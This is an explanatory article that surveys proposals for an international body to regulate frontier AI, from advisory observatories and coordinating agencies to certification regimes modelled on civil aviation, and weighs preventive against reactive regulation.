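# Proposals for a preventive global institution to regulate artificial intelligence

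## What preventive regulation is and what international bodies can do

Proposals for a preventive global institution to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) call for an international body that would address the risks of AI before they cause harm. Scholars, officials and leaders of AI companies have made dozens of them. The most modest would create a forum that gives advice and writes standards. Others would have an international body certify that companies or countries meet a safety standard, and the most far-reaching would create a treaty with inspectors who could stop the development of a dangerous system. Opponents argue that governments should regulate harm that AI has demonstrably caused. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can identify the risks early enough, whether law can adapt quickly and remain binding, and whether governments will join such a body before a disaster.

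### Rules before harm and rules after it

Preventive regulation covers rules and checks that apply before harm occurs, such as testing, licensing or limits on development. Reactive regulation covers the rules, liability and penalties that follow harm. Lawyers call the two *ex ante* and *ex post* regulation. Medicines are subject to both. In most countries a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the trial results and approved it. If the drug injures a patient anyway, the patient can sue.

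Reactive rules also change behaviour in advance, since a manufacturer that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. Preventive and reactive rules differ more in the information they need. A drug regulator has to judge a risk from incomplete evidence, and may approve a harmful drug or hold back a good one. A court can examine an actual injury but cannot undo it. Lawmakers can also choose an intermediate approach by setting a trigger in advance, meaning a test result or event that brings a stronger rule into force.

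In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described why it is hard to control a technology at the right time. His own short version, which appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts his argument that early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, control is expensive and slow.

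*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains both halves of the dilemma. Many effects become visible only after firms have sold a technology at scale and people have arranged their work and habits around it. By then, owners, employees and customers also have an interest in keeping it as it is. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up. Uncertainty also leaves room for political pressure. The article cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can sustain and political forces push for the optimistic estimate.

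The dilemma describes a tendency, and regulators have often coped with it. They have done well when a technology was new but its hazards were familiar, as with a novel engine that emits pollutants whose chemistry scientists already understand. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are rare and hard to predict but competent organisations run the systems and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The only large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. According to the article, regulators have had more trouble with risks that arise through newly identified mechanisms, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond, and capabilities that are diffuse and ill-defined. General-purpose AI seems to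 fit this last description better than a reactor does, although an AI component in an aircraft may not.

Collingridge himself did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite his dilemma but engage much less with his remedies. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer decisions they can correct, and to choose technologies that still perform tolerably when someone makes a mistake. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units and specialised, costly infrastructure.

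AI researchers now describe a similar problem as the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is intended to help policymakers deal with it. The report is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, mandated by the nations that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in Britain. In a passage reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026), the experts write that AI systems are gaining capabilities rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Some of the harms are already documented, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

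The precautionary principle is the best-known rule allowing governments to act without complete evidence. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that scientific uncertainty would not excuse them from taking cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. The principle does not specify which measures to take or how plausible the threat must be, and critics call it vague. The declaration also commits states to assess the environmental impact of risky projects beforehand and to develop laws that compensate victims of pollution, so its drafters evidently saw no conflict between prevention and liability.

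Anticipatory governance is a broader idea, which Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* defines as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston associates it with foresight, public engagement and integrating social questions into technical work. The approach has since entered official policy. In 2024, ministers from the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries welcomed the framework presented in its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies the idea to AI and argues that governance should steer investment and infrastructure before early choices become hard to reverse.

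### Frontier models and national borders

Most proposals for an international AI body concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary today, so lawmakers who need a fixed line sometimes use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

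Very few countries can build such models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites 2025 estimates that the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. He also cites a count that found public cloud data centres offering AI chips in only 30 countries. Use is much less concentrated than production. People abroad can use a model over the internet, and if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers set during training), they can download it and run it on their own machines. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under severe chip export restrictions, released a downloadable model, R1, that rivalled the leading proprietary systems. Gomes concludes that no single jurisdiction is likely to contain the spread of such models.

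Users who download a model can also remove its developer's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in 2025 that this can take only minutes and a few dozen training examples. A developer may therefore follow every rule at home while a user abroad runs an altered copy. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Ho and colleagues apply the term globally in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, because the potentially dangerous capabilities of advanced AI can harm people in countries that had no part in its development.

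National governments are poorly placed to deal with such effects alone. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, point out that separate national rules tend to conflict, which burdens anyone subject to more than one set. They add that domestic policymakers have limited power, and often limited will, to control the effects their decisions have abroad.

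### Who makes the rules, and how firmly they bind

A national legislature's laws bind people and companies within that state's jurisdiction. They can also affect products elsewhere, because a company that sells in many countries may apply the strictest large market's rules to all its products. Scholars call this pattern the "Brussels Effect" when the rules come from the European Union.

European Union law is supranational. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopt most of it on a proposal from the European Commission. An EU regulation binds companies directly in every member state, including, where the Council decides by majority, states whose ministers voted against it. The member states transferred this power to the Union by treaty, and the Union may legislate only within the powers they transferred.

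A treaty organisation usually has less power. Governments negotiate the treaty, which binds only the states that join it. It generally affects companies only after those states pass national laws to carry it out. Some treaties also let the organisation make further rules or check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it inspects nuclear sites.

International rules also differ in how much law they contain. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, measure this along three dimensions:

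- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- **Precision** is the degree to which it defines, without ambiguity, what they must or must not do.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it.

Hard law consists of precise, legally binding obligations that a third party can interpret and enforce. One example is TRIPs, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Soft law is weaker in obligation, precision or delegation to a third party, and includes guidelines, technical standards and declarations. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European and North American states set out principles for security and cooperation, is soft law because those states declared that it was not legally binding. Many agreements fall in between, as Abbott and colleagues show by giving high-or-low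 ratings to four instruments.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPs agreement | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |

Scholars draw the line between hard and soft law in slightly different places. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, following Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, treat an instrument as soft if it is soft on any one dimension. Abbott and colleagues consider a binding and precise treaty such as the Montreal Protocol fairly hard, even if it is soft on another dimension. In both usages, hardness describes the form of a rule, so a hard rule can require little of states, and states can break it.

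Hard law makes a state's promise more believable, because breaking it has more serious consequences, and it gives somebody the authority to settle points that the negotiators left vague. It is also rigid, and states that accept it give up much of their freedom to decide for themselves. States can agree on soft law faster and revise it more easily, but it puts less pressure on them to comply. Erdélyi and Goldsmith suggest that soft law suits new and uncertain subjects, where states want time to learn before they commit. Some soft law later becomes hard law. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an explicit statement of aspirations, and the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned many of them into binding obligations.

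Organisations vary along a similar scale. States establish a formal intergovernmental organisation, such as the United Nations or the World Trade Organization, by a binding international agreement. It has a defined membership, permanent staff and at least one organ that can take decisions as a body distinct from its members. An informal intergovernmental organisation, such as the G20 group of large economies, has no founding treaty. Vabulas and Snidal's *Cooperation under autonomy* describes such organisations as recurrent meetings of high-level state representatives that have no permanent secretariat and let governments cooperate while keeping their autonomy. A private body, such as the International Chamber of Commerce, has non-state members and exists under national law. Private bodies can directly make only soft law, though a government may later write a private standard into a statute.

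### Seven functions for an international AI body

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and gives the most complete account of what such bodies might do for AI. It treats a new institution as one option among several, since states could also rely on national laws with effects abroad, apply current international law to AI, or adapt an existing organisation. It identifies seven functions in the proposals, and the last column of the table shows whether each is preventive or reactive.

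| Function | What the body would do | Existing example | Is it preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish what experts agree on, without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Only indirectly, by informing rules |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states agree on a response and set informal norms | G7, OECD | Only through the norms that states adopt |
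| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules, help states apply them, certify compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | Yes, where the rules apply before harm |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Ban, license, monitor or inspect | IAEA | Yes, by definition |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Reduce weak points, give warnings, coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board | Partly |
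| International joint research | Pool money and talent in a shared project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Only in some versions |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Share a technology with those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Not in itself |

Enforcement is the clearest case of preventive regulation, because Maas and Villalobos define its purpose as preventing the production, spread or irresponsible deployment of something dangerous. Its tools include moratoria, export controls, licences, registers of key materials, and verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check that the others comply. Coordination is preventive when it concerns conditions that a developer must meet before releasing a model. One tool for this is certification, a formal finding that a model, company or country meets a stated safety standard.

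Stabilisation and emergency response is partly preventive, since it includes looking for weaknesses in advance, and partly reactive, since it includes organising countermeasures after an accident. Joint research usually regulates nobody, but a few proposals call for an international project with a monopoly on the most hazardous development, which would prevent others from attempting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already performs part of the scientific function. 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel.

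One organisation can perform several of these functions. The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons and runs a reserve of reactor fuel that states can draw on under certain conditions. Maas and Villalobos leave open whether AI needs a combined institution or a looser arrangement in which a new body steers the work of existing ones.

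## The case for a flexible institution that starts with advice and standards

Under the least demanding design for an international AI body, governments would set up an organisation to collect facts, advise them and draft standards, and would decide later, when they knew more, whether to give it binding authority. In 2018, Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, made an early and detailed proposal of this kind for a new intergovernmental body, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO). They revised the plan in 2020.

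### Why coordinate before states legislate

Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted the organisation set up quickly. In 2018 they cited recent turmoil in financial markets as a warning of what happens when regulators are unprepared, and wrote of AI, "We must get it right the first time." They hoped that officials, companies and academics who worked together early could act before AI caused harm.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith mainly argue that once states have developed diverging AI policies, they may be unable to withdraw them without political damage. A country is also most likely to accept an international rule that fits its existing institutions and culture. Each diverging national law therefore makes it harder to agree on a common rule later.

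International rules can also fail after governments have agreed on them. Groups that took no part in the negotiations, or didn't get what they wanted from them, may be strong enough at home to block a rule. Negotiators often cover their disagreements with vague wording, which each country then applies in its own way. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want companies, researchers and civil society to take part from the beginning so that they have less reason to resist later. A powerful state could impose its rules on weaker ones, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect the results to be symbolic and short-lived.

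Under the proposal, governments would start coordinating while their policies were still easy to change, and would adopt binding rules only once they better understood what they were regulating. This is one way of coping with Collingridge's dilemma.

By 2020 the OECD had opened an AI Policy Observatory, UNESCO was drafting ethical standards for AI, and France and Canada had announced the Global Partnership on AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith concluded that another new organisation would be counterproductive if one of these organisations could do the job. They still wanted an intergovernmental body to lead, because governments would then be directly involved and could make it more formal later. If the OECD took this role, it would have to find a way to represent countries outside its membership.

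### Six trade-offs between formal and informal bodies

To decide how formal the organisation should be, Erdélyi and Goldsmith took six trade-offs from earlier research on international law and institutions. Each sets an advantage of hard law and formal organisation against an advantage of soft law and informal organisation.

| Trade-off | Formal body with hard law | Informal body with soft law |
|---|---|---|
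| Commitment | Members make binding promises | Members can adjust their cooperation as they go |
| Delegation | A central authority takes decisions | States keep their autonomy |
| Control of information | Members pool information and can expose violations | Members keep information close |
| Transaction costs | Low in the long term | Low at the start |
| Administration | A central staff can draft rules, settle disputes and enforce | A minimal staff is enough |
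| Type of task | Routine problems | Crises and uncertainty |

States tend to choose binding commitments where they largely agree, or where violations are hard to detect and they need stronger assurance that others will comply. Violations of AI rules are hard to detect because checking on other countries takes technical expertise that weaker states often lack. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also expect states to want sincere cooperation, because no country can escape the changes that AI will bring. This seems optimistic, given that they also warn of an AI race in which competitors cut corners on safety. Despite these reasons for binding commitments, they favour flexible arrangements at first, because AI was so new that nobody could foresee the range of problems it would raise, and countries with very different values were bound to argue about them.

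A state that accepts an international rule or authority gives up some freedom of decision. This loss is particularly serious for AI because weapons and some kinds of data mining affect national security. Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore expect states to be reluctant, at least initially, to let an international body decide for them. But their analysis favours a strong body, because AI could shift the balance of power between countries, which gives each of them a reason to cheat, and because one country's AI policy affects others. They write that powerful collective oversight and enforcement will "probably be indispensable" in the long run, and they find it hard to avoid the conclusion that an organisation with binding authority to legislate, settle disputes and enforce would suit AI better. They recommend a weaker one because governments would not yet agree to anything else.

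Information sharing involves a similar trade-off. States have usually been cautious about sharing what they know of technologies that could change their fate, and an informal body lets them remain so. A treaty on particular uses of AI would require more openness, because members could not otherwise tell whether others were complying. Erdélyi and Goldsmith count this as a strong argument for starting with an informal body. But an advisory body needs good information to advise well, and its members would be free to withhold the most important part.

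Formal agreements take a lot of effort to reach, since diplomats must scrutinise the wording and national legislatures often have to approve it. They save effort later because members can handle recurring problems through standard procedures. In 2020 international discussions on AI were only beginning, and the powerful states seemed likely to want different things. A formal agreement would have taken a long time, and companies were already releasing unregulated systems. Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore put speed ahead of saving effort in the long term.

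They apply the same reasoning to administration. An organisation that has not settled its purpose, membership or agenda has little use for a large bureaucracy. If its members later adopt binding rules for some parts of AI, it will need staff to oversee compliance, resolve disputes and support enforcement.

The last trade-off concerns the type of task. Established systems manage routine problems well, but AI was complex, unpredictable and controversial, and the organisation would have had a very mixed membership. Uncertainty again favoured an informal start. The ideas and working methods that members developed together could become the basis of something more formal.

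They concluded that the IAIO should begin as an informal intergovernmental organisation in a neutral country. It would issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards to help national policymakers. They did not assume that it would have to become a formal organisation later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) grew into the World Trade Organization, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has remained informal and works well. In chemical and biological weapons control, an informal body, the Australia Group, works alongside a formal one, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

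Across all six trade-offs, the argument for a soft approach relies heavily on uncertainty and lack of consensus. Both can change, so the proposal is best read as advice about where to begin.

### Coordinating committees and a global observatory

In *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2015, the law professor Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach observed that many organizations often try to govern an emerging technology without coordinating with one another. Nanotechnology, for example, had more than a dozen significant soft-law initiatives from companies, campaign groups and public authorities, and nobody to reconcile them. Marchant and Wallach proposed a committee for each such technology to coordinate its governance, as a conductor does an orchestra.

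A committee would collect existing and proposed rules, identify gaps and contradictions, bring the interested parties together and publish recommendations. Its mandate would require it to look for soft measures first and turn to legislation only if those were impossible or insufficient. Marchant and Wallach thought that trying soft measures first could give the committee some leverage. The committee could tell an industry that the alternative to regulating itself was a law that would probably be more bureaucratic and less adaptable. Legislators might also take a request for a law more seriously if they knew the committee had tried everything else.

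The 2015 article was mainly about the United States. Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, extended the idea to a global committee for AI and robotics with national and regional counterparts. The committee would warn of emerging problems that existing programmes did not cover. As a first step, they suggested a global congress on algorithms whose workings people cannot fully inspect. The congress would draft guidelines on how to test such systems and where not to use them, and another meeting would revise the guidelines a few years later.

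Erdélyi and Goldsmith insisted on an intergovernmental body, whereas Wallach and Marchant would accept either a body inside the United Nations or a non-governmental organisation. Wallach and Marchant left open how their body would be funded, which is a serious gap because it would depend on its reputation. An earlier forum, the International Council on Nanotechnology, relied mainly on industry members who paid $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to join.

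The Global AI Observatory would have less to do with rules than either of these bodies. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, and that much of the most important work in AI is secret. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although the observatory would have to work far faster. It would carry out six activities:

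- keep a global database of AI incidents, with reports in a standard form
- register the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by the number of people affected, the hours they spend with the system and what is at stake
- publish shared data on AI spending, locations and uses
- run working groups on the effects of AI on areas such as jobs, education, the media and healthcare
- offer governments policy options and model laws that they could adapt
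- issue an annual report with forecasts, mainly about technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

Governments would decide what to do with the observatory's findings. The observatory itself would ideally set only rules on access to models, so that outsiders could examine them. People can support this plan without fearing extinction. Mulgan and colleagues themselves complained that "wild claims of existential risk" had distracted politicians and the media.

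Supporters of the observatory did not expect gathering facts to be enough. *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), developed by the ethics organisation Carnegie Council with the engineering association IEEE, made the observatory one of five components. Another would have limited powers to enforce global standards. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen add in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that only the enforcement component requires a treaty, so governments could start on the others immediately. The IAIO, by contrast, would be a single organisation that might acquire stronger powers as it matured. Under the framework, the observatory could keep gathering facts while a separate body enforced the standards, and companies might be more willing to share information with an institution that could not punish them.

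Other bodies have since taken on parts of the observatory's work. The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor, and a United Nations scientific panel was due to present its first, preliminary report in July 2026.

### An agency that starts as a coalition

That same month, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for a blueprint for a more permanent body, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Simon Chesterman, who leads work on AI governance at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had both worked on the United Nations' AI advisory body. They were responding in part to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just proposed a "simple framework" built around a forum led by the United States. They thought his forum was better than leaving every country to improvise, but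 objected that it gave the United Nations no place.

Chesterman and Hall give four reasons for a new agency. AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate. The European Union, the United States, China and others are taking different approaches to regulation. Leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability. And most countries have little say over a technology that will reshape their economies. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had hoped to prevent the regulatory split, but an agency founded now would have to reconcile existing national policies.

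The proposed agency would have four tasks:

- maintain a global evidence base
- support common standards for safety testing, model evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring
- help governments build the capacity to regulate
- provide a trusted forum for sharing information about the risks of frontier models.

Chesterman and Hall say that the agency would not license every model. That wording could still allow it to license a few especially dangerous ones, but they do not list licensing among its tasks. As they describe it, a developer could release a model without asking the agency.

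They also argue that the agency can begin without a universal treaty, because waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies could start the work. The states they have in mind include the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Singapore, India, Japan and the Gulf countries. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not let either delay the start. The coalition could build on an international network of government AI institutes that is already developing shared methods of measurement and evaluation.

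A coalition is faster than the United Nations but less inclusive. Chesterman and Hall praise the UN process because it gives every country a seat, which their proposed agency would not do at first. A coalition without the United States and China would lack authority over most of the companies that build frontier models. It could still produce useful tests and train regulators, and its members could apply common standards in their own markets.

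*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against a broad AI agency without a specific mandate and suggests that the UN has more to offer in technical standards and ethics. Chesterman and Hall's list of tasks partly addresses this concern, although a "global evidence base" could cover almost anything.

### Monitoring, early warning and rules that expire

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) goes into more detail about how a flexible system would keep up with the technology. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included Wendy Hall and staff of Chinese technology companies. It is dated November 2025, eight months before Chesterman and Hall called for their agency.

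Governments usually take years to negotiate international rules, while developers update AI systems within months or even weeks. Regulators also lack good indicators of risk and mature tools for testing models. The report therefore recommends an international monitoring network in which developers and others would disclose the capabilities of leading models and any safety incidents. Members would regularly run joint tests and publish the results.

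Standards bodies would review AI safety standards at fixed intervals, so that outdated rules would not stay in force simply because nobody had reviewed them. The major economies would begin recognising one another's test results and certificates for high-risk uses, which would spare developers repeated tests and make it harder for them to seek out the weakest regulator.

The report also proposes that the level of discussion should depend on the size of the risk. Technical experts would handle routine matters, and specialised international organisations would handle risks in their own sectors. A risk that might affect whole systems would go to national representatives and, if necessary, to senior government leaders. This resembles a limited trigger, because a larger risk would change who meets but would not automatically bring a stronger rule into force.

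Elsewhere, the World Internet Conference report goes well beyond advice. It would require companies to assess risks in a standard way and share information, and it envisages international conventions that gradually create obligations for states. For potential catastrophes, it proposes joint emergency measures, including suspending hazardous research and halting dangerous deployments. Like Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal, it starts with cooperation but eventually calls for powers that only governments can supply.

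### A dangerous capability in one laboratory

An imaginary case shows how these designs might work together. Suppose a company finds in internal tests that its unreleased model can guide a person without scientific training through making a dangerous pathogen. The company's home country belongs to an agency like the one Chesterman and Hall propose, and so do several countries where competitors are building similar models.

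The agency would learn of the discovery only if somebody told it. The company might report the result to the agency's forum, either directly or through its government. An employee might also come forward, and Mulgan and colleagues suggest copying the generous rewards that the United States government offers to whistleblowers. The registers in the Carnegie Council framework would probably not include the model, because they mainly cover systems that developers have released or are about to put to use. The company's government might also keep the finding secret for national security reasons.

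If the report did arrive, the agency could ask specialists in several countries to repeat the test, since a single result might be wrong. It could warn other members in a closed forum that their own companies were likely to reach the same capability soon, because a public warning might help someone misuse the model. It could advise the company to strengthen its safeguards before release and to keep the model's weights private. Standards bodies could add the new test to the next revision of their standards, and the agency could offer model legislation to governments without rules of their own. Under the World Internet Conference's scheme, the matter would also move quickly from technical experts to ministers.

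All of this would be advice. The agency could not demand a copy of the model, inspect the laboratory, stop further training, forbid the release, fine the company or oblige the home government to act. If that government accepted the advice and had suitable laws, it could impose the restrictions itself. If it refused, other members could ban the product in their own markets, but this would do little once people had downloaded the published weights. A competitor in a country outside the coalition might not hear the warning or might ignore it.

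### Whether advice can restrain a determined developer

Critics can fairly say that the system is weakest where it matters most, because a single developer that ignored good advice could cause a catastrophe even if most others followed it. Such a developer might believe that a rival would release the same capability within weeks. Its government might agree, since governments are reluctant to hold back a new technology through early regulation when international competition is intense, according to Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Wallach and Marchant accept that soft law has an "obvious weakness" because it is difficult or impossible to enforce directly.

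They answer that other institutions can enforce it indirectly. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's failure to honour its public commitments as deception. A court can use a private standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, so compliance offers some protection in a lawsuit and non-compliance becomes evidence of negligence. Governments and large companies can refuse to buy from suppliers that do not meet a standard. Insurers can make good risk management a condition of cover, as some have done for nanotechnology since their heavy losses over asbestos. Research funders and scientific journals can set conditions too.

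These pressures work best on a developer that needs customers, insurance or grants. A military laboratory needs none of them in the usual way, and a very rich company may be able to do without insurance. Purchasers and insurers can influence a developer before anything goes wrong, but a negligence case normally follows an injury, so part of the enforcement behind this preventive design is reactive. Indirect enforcement may also be absent. About two-thirds of the 634 AI soft-law programmes counted in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

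Supporters can also reply that the agency would help national governments restrain developers, rather than do so by itself. Governments have the power to restrain developers, but Chesterman and Hall point out that most lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI meaningfully. An agency that gave them tests, evidence and trained staff would make their own binding laws more effective. This argument is persuasive for countries that want to regulate but do not know how, but less so where the government hosting the laboratory understands the danger and prefers to take the risk.

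Finally, supporters argue that no strong treaty is available today, so demanding one leaves the world with nothing in the meantime. Wallach and colleagues would prefer a treaty but think that AI governance cannot wait for it, and that states can build on soft arrangements if they later agree to one. Tests and definitions developed by an advisory body would be useful to a stronger successor, but that successor could take a long time to arrive. GATT, the best-known of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's examples of an informal arrangement that became more formal, took effect in 1948, and the World Trade Organization did not replace it until 1995. Erdélyi and Goldsmith do not name a trigger that would make the change come sooner for AI.

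## The case for an international certifier of frontier AI

An advisory agency cannot make governments or companies take its advice. An international certifier would give them a stronger reason to comply, because a country or company without its certificate would lose access to benefits such as foreign markets, specialised chips or the most capable AI models. The certifier would publish its findings and the states that control the markets and chips would act on them, so it would not need the power to shut anything down.

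### From a standard to the loss of access

Certification would work in five steps:

1. The certifier sets a minimum standard, which defines the models it covers, the dangers a developer must test for and the security the developer must maintain.
2. The developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator tests the model.
3. Auditors check that the tests were adequate and that the developer, or the government supervising it, follows the standard in practice.
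4. The certifier issues, refuses or withdraws a certificate.
5. Participating states deny uncertified countries or companies access to their markets, chips or models.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns of two common failures. Holders may display a certificate without meeting its requirements, or they may meet every requirement and the scheme may still miss its goal. For example, a frontier model could pass every test and still have a dangerous capability that nobody had thought to test for.

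*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible institutions. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need for safety research.

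Monitoring could be light, with countries reporting on themselves as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or extend to audits of national regulators and even inspections of data centres. Ho and colleagues suggested that states might refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, and that countries that joined might get access to the Collaborative's technology as a reward. They were unsure whether international standards could keep up with AI.

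### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the certifier's role in more detail. It proposes an International AI Organization, almost the same name that Erdélyi and Goldsmith chose for their advisory body. This organization would certify that a country regulates AI properly, and would normally leave regulating companies to that country's own regulator.

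The idea comes largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state supervises aviation and publishes the results. National authorities, not ICAO, license airlines and crews and impose penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. An airline that wants to serve the largest markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home, which gives its government a commercial reason to provide one.

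Trager and colleagues sketched three kinds of national licence for AI. A developer would need the first for each model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Before building the model, it would have to tell the regulator about the training data and hardware. The second would permit a company to train large models at all, and would depend on its security and past conduct. The third would be required for operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, who could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers. The international organisation would check that a country had written such rules into law and could enforce them. It would probably also look at results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it judges countries' measures against money laundering by 11 outcomes.

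Other states would penalize an uncertified country by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI. A carmaker there that built a local model into its cars might then be unable to sell them abroad. Other states could also stop exporting AI chips to the country. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the regime this way and that the trade rules would then draw others in.

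The strongest version would make these trade bans a condition of certification, so a state that refused to impose them would lose its own certificate. This would give states a reason to enforce the bans. Agreements between states often go unenforced because punishing a violator is costly, and each state would rather leave it to another. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. They also admit that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left, since others might then weaken their commitments or leave too.

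Governments that host leading AI companies fear that a foreign inspector might pass on technical secrets. Relying on national regulators would help ease this fear, because each government's own officials would deal with its companies. A country too small to supervise AI companies itself could ask the international organisation to do so.

In the earlier example, a company has an unreleased model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Under jurisdictional certification, the national regulator would already know about the model and could forbid its release. If the regulator allowed the release, international auditors might later judge the country's oversight inadequate and withdraw its certificate. By then people could have downloaded the weights. The threat of losing trade gives a government a good reason to maintain a competent regulator, but it works too slowly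 to stop a particular release.

Aviation is also an easier case than AI. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and the authorities there can turn it away, whereas people can copy software or use it over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to adapt to this. Powerful states also want much the same thing from air safety, but with AI, a government might use the audits to learn what a rival's companies can do. Partly for such reasons, the plan leaves out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

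### A UN agency or a US-led forum

In 2024 the ethicist Peter Kirchschläger proposed a United Nations agency with regulatory authority to help decide which AI products reach the market. The International Data-Based Systems Agency, which he presented in Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight*, would also promote safe and peaceful uses of AI and ensure that AI systems respect human rights. An international body would then judge products as well as the governments that regulate them. States would give up considerable sovereignty, because they would have less freedom to decide what companies may sell in their own countries.

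Sam Altman of OpenAI would put the United States in the lead. At the AI Impact Summit in 2026, he said the world may need something like the IAEA for AI (Outlook India, *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator*, 2026). In June, at the G7 summit in France, he and other executives talked with heads of government about an international forum, and on 1 July he set out the idea in the *Financial Times*.

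SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman's proposed forum would set standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of models, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes a body that would certify both countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Trager and colleagues rely mainly on the threat of losing trade, while Altman also offers access to the technology as a reward, which his own company would help to supply.

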